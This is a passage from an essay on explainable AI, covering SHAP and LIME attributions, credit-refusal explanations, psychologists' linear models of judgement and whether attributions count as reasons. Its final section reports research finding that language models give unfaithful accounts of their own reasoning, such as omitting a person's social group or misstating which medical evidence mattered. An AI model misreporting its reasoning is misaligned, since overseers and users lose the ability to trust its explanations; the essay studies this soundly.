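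This is an improvement for finding out which features the decision depended on. The new value function also takes the threshold into account, because it works with decisions instead of scores. For the lender who gives points for income and history, the corrected scores are 1 and 0 in the middle row of the table, where only income mattered, but ½ and ½ in both the top and bottom rows. An applicant still can't tell whether she needed both factors or either one would have been enough, because the corrected scores divide credit by the same rule as before.

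Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with those from the SHAP program on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two rankings' average agreement about the top five features ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset about irises to 0.00 for the digits. The choice of value function matters in practice, but the comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the corrected scores served as the standard. For complex models, the researchers' program checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. In an image with hundreds of pixels, two top-five lists could easily have nothing in common even if both picked out the same part of the picture.

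### Would raising a feature raise the score?

Many decisions depend on amounts, such as an income or a debt, and people want to know which way to move them. A positive attribution seems to answer this, but Kumar and colleagues give a simple counterexample:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

The feature x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average output is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and since x is the only feature, its attribution is the full difference of 2. But x = 1 is the top of the curve, so raising x to 2 or lowering it to 0 would reduce her score to 1. The attribution correctly shows that she scores above average because of x, but it doesn't show whether a higher x would raise or lower her score.

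Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and *linearity*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity requires that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own term were the whole model.

A single feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Suppose a model gives a score of 0 to someone with no savings and 2 to someone with savings of 10. Completeness requires the attribution to savings to be 2. In one such model, the score might rise steadily from 0 to 2. In another, it might climb to 3 at savings of 8 and then fall, passing through 2 at savings of 10. The attribution is the same in both, but a little more saving raises the score in the first model and lowers it in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show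 that, under certain conditions, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution for the feature, some model has both.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the model class must include models that behave in the chosen way near the input and follow a few straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't. The theorem as stated doesn't cover yes-or-no features like those in the loan example, but the lender that requires both documents and the lender that requires either one already show that equal attributions can go with opposite answers.

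The theorem's conclusion is that a user may do no better than random guessing, in a precise sense. Imagine a rule that looks at the attribution and decides whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Its specificity is its lowest chance of answering "raise" among all the models where that is correct, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "lower" among all the models where that is correct. Tossing a coin gives 50% for both. Always answering "raise" gives 100% and 0%. For any rule that uses only the attribution, the theorem states that

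specificity + sensitivity ≤ 100%,

which is what a user could achieve without looking at the model at all.

This is the worst case among all models in the class, so it does not mean that attributions point the wrong way half the time for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at average cases. One was the family of curves a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, which is simple enough that users might expect attributions to be reliable. Given a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

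They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output tended to rise and whether it varied much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted both little better than chance in almost all the experiments. LIME and methods based on the gradient at the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the images.

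The experiment about direction seems unfair to SHAP in one respect. Its rule treats a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature will raise the output. But even in a linear model that rewards income, someone with a below-average income would get a negative attribution for it, and the rule would wrongly predict that earning more would lower her output. Dividing the attribution by her income minus the average would correct this. The same flaw may explain why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since nobody is below the minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues can reply that published applications use attributions in this way. Their theorem isn't affected, because it covers every possible rule, including one that divides by this difference.

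An attribution near zero can be as misleading as a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. That doesn't follow from the values alone, because a criterion's effects could cancel out, as they do for the fraud alarm that goes off when only one document shows a job.

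### Asking the model directly

The theorem still allows several ways to find the effect of a change. If the model is known to be linear, attributions and a baseline are enough. For very small changes, the model's rate of change at the input is enough, and complete methods do worse only because they also depend on the model's behavior far from the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs.

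They calculate how many runs this takes when a user wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a certain range. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the input. The user tries n random values within a range of width δ and looks for effects of at least ε. The test never reports an effect that doesn't exist, and it finds a real one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ.

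With L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows very quickly if several features can change together. For ten pixels where a watermark might appear on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs.

Three runs, each changing one feature, would be enough to show that only verification gets the refused applicant the loan. If an applicant had two gaps that were each sufficient for a refusal, no single change would work and the lender would have to try pairs. With many features, there are too many combinations to try, but most people will only want to know about the few features they could realistically change.

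A change in someone's life can also alter several of the model's inputs at once. For example, a person who earns more by taking a new job may lose points for having been in the job for only a month. The model can compute the score for a modified application, but telling whether anyone could submit that application requires other knowledge.

### Reasons for refusing credit

*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) reports that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to disclose the "specific reasons" why they rejected an applicant. It describes a Californian named Joseph whom Bank of America turned down for a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank told him in a letter that it had based its decision partly on a different score, from a company called SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated this score and got no satisfactory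 answer. The company used a neural network trained on data that included phone bills and payday loans.

The factor named in the letter was itself the output of a model, so Joseph could not tell which of his bills or loans had counted against him, let alone what would have changed the result.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of explanation he might have received. A feature-importance explanation gives a feature's weight, for example that an income of $40,000 made up 30% of the negative contribution. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a salary above $50,000. A recourse explanation recommends the best way to improve, such as paying off the credit card with the largest debt. According to the paper, American credit companies have historically given only the first kind and left customers to work out the rest.

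Customers can work out what would have changed a decision if their credit score is a simple sum. The paper presents the traditional FICO credit score as a linear model in which payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and credit mix for 10% each. It infers that reducing the amounts owed by x would improve the score by 0.30·x. This inference is too hasty because the details of the score are proprietary, so a customer doesn't know how many units of x she gains by repaying $1,000. The percentages are also the same for everyone, so they can't explain why a lender refused one person and not another. Even a customer who knew her exact score would also need to know the lender's threshold.

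With a neural network, we can no longer simply calculate from the weights what would have changed the decision, and a lender who uses attributions to choose the "specific reasons" has to make decisions that the applicant never sees. The lender in our example will cite the refused applicant's default in its letter if it compares her with a blank application, but will cite the missing check first if it compares her with a successful applicant. Either letter would give specific factors based on correct calculations. But after reading the first, she might wait years for the default to disappear from her record and then be refused again.

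*Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that rejected applicants should get counterfactuals instead of weights, because they care most about whether the decision was fair. It proposes giving them evidence that changes within their control would have led to an approval, and that changes to irrelevant attributes, such as group membership, would not have. The second kind of counterfactual would have exposed the invented admissions rule in which a rejected woman's gender had an attribution of 0, since a man with the same application would have been admitted.

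But this test can also miss discrimination. A model that has no column for gender will give the same answer whichever gender we imagine for the applicant, even if it relies on another column that closely tracks gender. To detect that, an investigator would have to change that column too, and know which other parts of the application would have been different for a man.

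## Is a weighted sum that predicts a model's decisions an account of its reasons?

Psychologists faced a version of this question decades before anyone asked it about neural networks. To study how a clinician makes diagnoses, they showed her many patients' files, each with the same list of test scores, and recorded her judgement of each patient. Regression then gave the weights that best reproduced her judgements:

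J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

J is the judgement, each x is a test score or other piece of information (a *cue*), and each b is that cue's weight. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, warned that such a formula can reproduce the judgements without describing how the clinician reached them. He called such models *paramorphic*, a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite, for example, have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, so chemical analysis can't distinguish them.

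Hoffman also proposed converting the coefficients into relative weights. He standardized the variables, multiplied each coefficient by the correlation between its cue and the judgement, then divided by R², the share of the variation in the judgements that the formula accounts for. These weights total 1 by definition, however the clinician thinks. The total of Shapley values is also fixed by their definition.

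### How well sums predict people

Clinicians often said they looked for patterns and did not just count symptoms. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer tested this in 1968 with radiologists, who judged from a short list of X-ray signs how likely it was that a stomach ulcer was malignant. The design allowed for 57 interactions between the signs. The largest accounted for only about 3% of the variation in a radiologist's judgements, while a plain sum of the signs' separate effects accounted for roughly 90% of the consistent part.

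*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell from personality tests whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. A weighted sum fitted to a clinician's judgements usually predicted the actual diagnosis slightly better than the clinician did, with average correlations of 0.31 for the weighted sums and 0.28 for the clinicians. The usual explanation is that the weighted sum applies the clinician's policy without her lapses of attention.

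*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that, for the same patients, formulas with random weights of the right sign had an average correlation of 0.30 with the diagnoses, while equal weights reached 0.34. These formulas were predicting the diagnoses, not the clinicians' judgements, but the results show how little a formula's success can depend on its exact weights. If very different weights predict a clinician's judgements almost equally well, good predictions are weak evidence that the clinician uses any particular set of them.

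### Multiplication that looks like addition

The title of an earlier paper by Goldberg, *Simple Models or Simple Processes?* (1968), states the puzzle. The clinicians may have been adding, but a sum can also fit well when the process is quite different.

Suppose someone rates applicants from 1 to 7 on income and on reliability, and multiplies the ratings. If all 49 combinations are equally common, each rating has an average of 4 and a variance of 4. The best additive formula is 4 times the income rating plus 4 times the reliability rating, minus 16. The variance of the products is 144, and the formula accounts for 128 of it, or 89%. If the ratings run only from 3 to 5, the same formula accounts for 98%. A researcher who allowed for some inconsistency in the judgements could easily conclude that this person adds the ratings.

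The errors are largest in unusual cases. An applicant with ratings of 1 and 7 has a product of 7, but the formula gives her 16. For two ratings of 1, the product is 1 and the formula gives −8. So the sum can predict most decisions and still be wrong about an applicant with high income and no reliability, where the difference between adding and multiplying matters most.

A sum can even predict every choice of someone who bases each one on a single cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein studied rules of this kind in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996). Suppose a loan officer can fund only one of two applicants. If just one of them has a clean repayment record, she picks that one. Otherwise she compares their incomes, and if those are equally good, she compares how long they have been customers. If the three cues are given weights of 4, 2 and 1, she always picks the applicant with the higher total,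 because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1.

The weighted sum predicts every decision correctly, but in many of them the officer never looked at the second and third cues. "She chose him for his clean record" would be a complete account of her reasons in such a case. Observing more of her choices can't reveal this, because the sum and the rule predict the same choice every time. A researcher would have to find out which parts of the file she opened, or how long she took.

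### Stated weights and fitted weights

In studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed in 1971, researchers also asked judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Compared with the regression weights, judges gave too many points to minor cues and too few to major ones. Three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation, although the judges thought they were using many more.

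Some of this is probably poor self-knowledge, but the two kinds of weight can also differ because they measure different things. Take the income part of the loan model, 4·I·V, and suppose that half of all applicants have a good income and 95% pass the check, independently. Income alone then accounts for about 90% of the variation in the score, verification for about 5%, and their interaction for the remaining 5%. Regression gives verification a small weight because nearly all applicants pass the check. A loan officer who gave 50 points to each would seem badly mistaken about her own policy, but she would be right that neither fact counts without the other.

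The old studies are a reason for caution about attributions, because they show that a weighted sum can fit decisions closely without identifying the process that produced them. They also show that a mismatch between stated and fitted weights doesn't by itself mean the stated weights are wrong.

### Is it enough to be brief and predictive?

Zerilli defends short, idealised explanations partly by comparing machines with people. Machines now do jobs that people used to do, and we ordinarily assess officials' decisions by the beliefs and aims they cite. He argues that we should hold machines to the same standard unless there is a special reason not to, since we can't follow the workings of either a brain or a deep network step by step. He therefore asks that an explanation of a machine's decision predict the machine's behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their own behaviour.

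Prediction matters to Zerilli because it tests the explanation. If the factors someone cites really were at work, we should be able to predict the same result from them if events were replayed. If a parole officer has a secret connection with a prisoner, his stated reasons are no guide to what he will do. Zerilli thinks the supervised systems he discusses have an advantage here because they are too simple to have hidden motives.

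Zerilli gives the example of a tool for predicting reoffending. It used 137 variables, but Dressel and Farid found that they could predict its scores from just an offender's age and number of previous convictions. Their simpler model is paramorphic in Hoffman's sense, because it predicts the scores but its two variables may stand in for others. Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if a tool actually used age and criminal history and these were correlated with race, but he would still value the explanation if it predicted the scores. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know who will get high scores, but a court that wants to know whether the tool uses race needs an explanation that identifies the variables it actually uses.

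We can also test the weights of the original loan by his standard. The sum 2·I + 2·V − 2·D gives the right decision for six of the eight possible applicants. It wrongly approves the two with no default who have a good income or a successful check but not both. If all eight are equally common, the sum is better than tossing a coin, but a rule that refuses everybody does equally well, because the lender approves only two of the eight.

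The sentence "the lender approves people with a verified good income" is shorter than the list of weights and predicts better, getting all eight cases right. Zerilli's argument therefore still holds if the model is far from additive, but it no longer supports using weights, because by his own standards an explanation that states the condition is better.

### Do people's reasons work differently?

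A second weakness of the comparison with people is that, as Zerilli and others note, people's explanations of their own decisions are often wrong too. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points out that experts often decide well and then rationalise what they did. In experiments by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked the participants to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had turned down.

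When the same people chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for. In a similar study, Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which political statement they had agreed with. The resulting change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had argued for the view they wrongly took to be theirs.

Someone who gives a reason also makes a commitment, which can change how they decide later. Philosophers who study this effect call it *mindshaping*. If a manager says that he rejected an applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with less, his colleagues will complain. Knowing this, he has a motive to make his later decisions match what he said, so a reason that was false when he gave it can become true of those later decisions.

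LIME and SHAP have no such effect on the models they explain. If the weights are wrong, they will stay just as wrong unless a programmer changes something. This difference undermines the assumption that explanations with equal error at the start will be equally reliable later, and it holds whether or not the model is additive. It doesn't prove that people's explanations predict better overall, because people also fail to live up to their reasons, and nobody seems to have measured overall accuracy directly.

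Language models are a partial exception, because the text a model produces becomes part of its input for the rest of the conversation. A stated reason can therefore influence the next answer. That influence ends with the conversation unless someone stores the reason or trains the model on it.

### Weights as an idealisation

Critics call additive explanations rationalisations. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe Steve, whom a black-box model has refused a loan. LIME builds a linear formula that would also refuse Steve and presents its coefficients as the explanation. But another applicant, Stacey, would get a formula with different coefficients. A linear formula can match the model's decision for one applicant without matching its decisions for others.

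A holist about reasons expects the same fact to weigh more in one case than in another, so different weights for different people are not a serious objection in themselves. The more important objection is that the formula is false even for Steve, because the model never computed it.

Defenders answer that many false models in science help people understand things. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature by assuming that its molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. Real molecules do both, but a student who learns the law still understands something about gases. Similarly, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes that the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the model isolates the long-term advantage of helping those who help you.

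On this view, LIME's linear formula is another useful idealisation. It is simple enough to follow, it marks what made no difference, for instance by greying out most of a photograph, and it focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones people care about.

The argument answers the objection that an explanation must copy the model's calculation, but whether it helps in a given case depends on what the idealisation leaves out. The ideal gas law ignores interactions between molecules, which works for thin gases because the interactions are small. In dense gases they are larger, and physicists add terms for them. In the loan example, income affects the decision only through an interaction. An explanation that leaves out the interaction can't account for income's effect, just as the ideal gas law can't explain why steam condenses, because condensation depends on the attraction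 between molecules.

The greying out can also mislead. If a lender accepts either a payslip or a tax return and an applicant has both, LIME with a narrow enough kernel width would mark both documents as irrelevant, even though she needed at least one of them.

A more careful defence, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, holds that approximate explanations can give justified insight when researchers define the explanations' limits and test their reliability. In *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Inkeri Koskinen, Peters (2024) argues that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's output, which Koskinen had denied. He suggests that some uncertainty about what caused an output need not disqualify the explanation, because any inductive conclusion might be wrong, including those of science done entirely by people.

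That is true of uncertainty, but a sum fitted to a model whose inputs interact strongly makes systematic errors. More samples will make the estimated coefficients more precise, but the formula will still be wrong. The conditions in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* are therefore essential. For the original loan example, a statement of limits would have to include that the weights don't apply to anyone with an unverified income, and this exception covers most of what the weights leave out.

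### What a person with the final say needs to know

The case for explaining machines by reasons is strongest where a person has to approve or overrule a recommendation. Suppose a hiring system gives a low rank to a candidate a manager thought highly of. If he doesn't know what the ranking is based on, he can't tell whether it reflects something he missed or an error by the system, so his decision will be arbitrary either way. He might also follow a biased recommendation without being able to know that he is discriminating, and then it is hard to hold him responsible.

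Philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. A *normative reason* is a fact that favours an action. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that someone acts on, even if it is false or irrelevant. Someone who eats spinach because he wrongly thinks it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason, but the supposed iron content is not a normative reason to eat it. Those who want machines to give reasons usually define a system's motivating reasons by function, so any information that plays the right role in producing a recommendation can count as one, whether or not the system is aware of it.

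The manager needs to know what that role is. In one example from this debate, the candidate has a degree from Yale, but her mother bribed the university to admit her. The system no longer counts the degree in her favour, and it also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. The manager agrees about the degree, but he thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company, so for him the bribe is a reason to hire her.

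Suppose someone tells him the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. This is correct, but he can't tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against her directly, or both. He agrees with the system about one of these roles and disagrees about the other.

A weighted sum doesn't help him either. Let the degree be worth 3 unless there was a bribe, and let the bribe itself subtract 1:

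f = 3·Y·(1 − B) − B

For this candidate the score is −1, and the Shapley values from a blank application are +1.5 for the degree and −2.5 for the bribe. The manager would conclude that the degree still counted in her favor, although the system disregarded it. He would also read the whole −2.5 as a penalty for the bribe, although that penalty is only 1 point.

This argument depends heavily on whether the model is additive. If it is, and the manager understands the features, the weights may be all he needs to find where he and the system differ. If the model isn't additive, then by the same argument he needs something other than a weighted sum. The argument's defenders suggest fitting a simpler model near the case in question, as LIME does, but choosing one to which we can properly attribute reasons. Such a model would need to represent disablers and enabling conditions as well as weights.

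### Can attributions be reasons at all?

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, thinks it is a mistake to treat attributions as accounts of a model's reasons. Theories of what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons fall into two main families, and he argues that attributions don't count as such explanations under either.

On the first view, a reason is a causal state or a disposition of the agent. A person who refuses a loan because of a default takes the default to count against lending. Graff can't see how a black-box model's internal states could amount to treating one thing as counting for or against another. On the second view, an explanation by reasons is an interpretation that shows the decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why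 the decision-maker regards this as a reason, and it must make sense to credit the decision-maker with recognisable concerns.

The loan officer can explain that she counts the default against the applicant because people who have defaulted are more likely to do so again, and because the bank wants its money back. The model subtracts 2 for the default, and the only explanation for this is how the developers built or trained it. The purposes in that explanation are the developers' own.

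Zerilli takes his reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We predict a chess program's moves most easily by treating it as a player that wants to win and knows the rules. When this works well enough, Dennett thinks we may say the program has beliefs and desires, without looking for anything further inside it. Zerilli extends this to networks, so that a parole tool's "beliefs" are its inputs and the generalisations it has learned, and its "desire", which he admits is rather trivial, is to assign a risk score.

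The desire to assign a score is so trivial that it hardly answers Graff's second objection. It doesn't explain why anyone should care about a default, in the way that wanting to win explains why a chess player should care about a fork. The tool would "want" to assign scores just as much if it had learned that defaults were a good sign. Treating the tool as an agent may help us predict its scores, but the people who use it have to supply the normative part of the explanation.

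Additivity makes no difference to this dispute. If the lender's model really is 2·I + 2·V − 2·D, every attribution is a true weight in the formula, and the weights predict every decision. Graff would still deny that the formula has reasons, and he would be right if reasons require an attitude towards what counts in favour of what. He concludes that we should treat attributions as causal explanations, and warns that people may rely on them too much if we call them reasons. Someone content with the functional notion can still call them reasons, provided they don't expect answers to the further questions.

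Babic and colleagues accept that LIME and SHAP can't supply motivating reasons but deny that we need such reasons. They hold that the morally important question is whether normative reasons support the decision. They compare this with an appeal court, which checks whether a trial judge made errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. Similarly, researchers don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because they trust the trials and the institutions behind it. If a program decides who gets a donated kidney, people want to know above all whether the distribution is fair.

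This is convincing for a policy as a whole, but less so for a single refusal, since a decision can have a good justification that played no part in it. A lender could cite a default as its reason when the model had actually responded to the applicant's race. To show that understanding a program needn't make us trust it, Babic and colleagues imagine an organ-allocation program that is fair and easy to understand except that it disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. But the example also shows that understanding is useful, because people have to find the rule about cars before they can object to it.

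### Is a feature a consideration?

All of this assumes that the weighted items could be reasons. A consideration is a fact, such as that the applicant defaulted last year. A column in a table comes close, because a 1 in column D means that she did. A word does not come close, because "defaulted" appears in both "she defaulted" and "she has never defaulted", which support opposite conclusions.

A model can rely on the fact that an application contains a particular word, but that fact isn't a reason to refuse a loan. The word favours refusal only through the meaning of its sentence, which depends on the other words. Pixels are even further from being reasons. A single white pixel favours no conclusion, though a white patch around an animal may be snow, and snow may be evidence about where someone took the picture. When we explain a classifier's answer by the snow, we use a concept that a person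 supplied after looking at the highlighted patches.

This interpretation can be wrong even if every number is right. An interaction between "never" and "defaulted" may only reflect how a sentence expresses one consideration, while the one between income and verification reflects how the lender uses two separate facts.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, start from a network's neurons rather than its inputs. They assign each neuron, or group of neurons, a *reason vector*, which they interpret partly in logical and partly in probabilistic terms. This accounts for the possibility that a single neuron plays a part in several concepts. They report that intervening on neurons according to these vectors changed the output as expected. Such an intervention is better evidence than a good fit because it tests what the parts do. It could tell us that some part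 of a network supports one answer over another. Graff could still ask in what sense the network regards that support as a reason.

Even a plain fact about a person may be a reason for one thing and not for another. Zerilli discusses a system which found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because doctors treated them more aggressively. Asthma was therefore good evidence of recovery in that hospital system, and a correct attribution would give it a weight in favour of a low risk score, but it would be a terrible reason to send someone home. The score is a prediction, and the weights are at best weights of evidence for it. Deciding what to do about the prediction involves other considerations.

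### Asking the model for its weights

We can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the replies are not really explanations. The model produces its reply in a new run, by predicting a likely continuation of the text, just as it produced the original answer. Nothing in this procedure requires the second run to draw on the computation that produced the answer.

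Lindsey and colleagues found a clear example of the gap when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Some of its internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while others worked out the last digit, and together these gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which also gives 95 but isn't what the model did.

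The procedure can produce a true account but doesn't guarantee one. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented preferences for many kinds of decision, such as choosing between flats, loans or holidays, by giving each attribute a random weight. In one decision, natural light might matter a lot and quiet surroundings only a little. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on example choices that followed these weights, then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

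The answers tracked the weights the models had learned. Because the weights were random, the models could not have got them right by repeating what people usually say about flats. Further training in giving accurate reports improved the answers, even about decisions the researchers had not trained the models to make. The experiment resembles the psychologists' one with 100 points, but has the great advantage that the researchers chose the policy themselves.

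But the policy was also additive. Because the models learned to imitate a weighted sum, the experiment doesn't show whether their ordinary choices are additive. It also doesn't show how they made the choices they learned. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same choices as the loan officer who goes through her cues in order, and a model could learn either procedure from the examples. Its report of "4, 2 and 1" would match its choices in both cases, but would describe how it made them only if it used the weighted sum.

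In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) studied decisions that nobody had designed to follow a formula. They compared the concepts that a model's explanation presents as influential with those that affect its answer. A second language model rewrote each question to change one concept, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptom, while keeping the question realistic. A statistical model then estimated the effect of each change. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations left out the influence of a person's social group. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

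This method works with concepts rather than words, so it comes closer to comparing considerations with considerations. It also doesn't assume that the concepts' effects are additive. However, changing one concept at a time can make a true explanation look unfaithful if either of two symptoms would have been enough for the diagnosis.

The form of the question also matters. If Plunkett and colleagues had trained a model on the choices of the original lender, whose score was 4·I·V − 2·D, and had asked it for three weights, no answer could have been right for every applicant. If the model had answered in its own words, it could at least have correctly stated the rule that a good income counts only if the lender has verified it.
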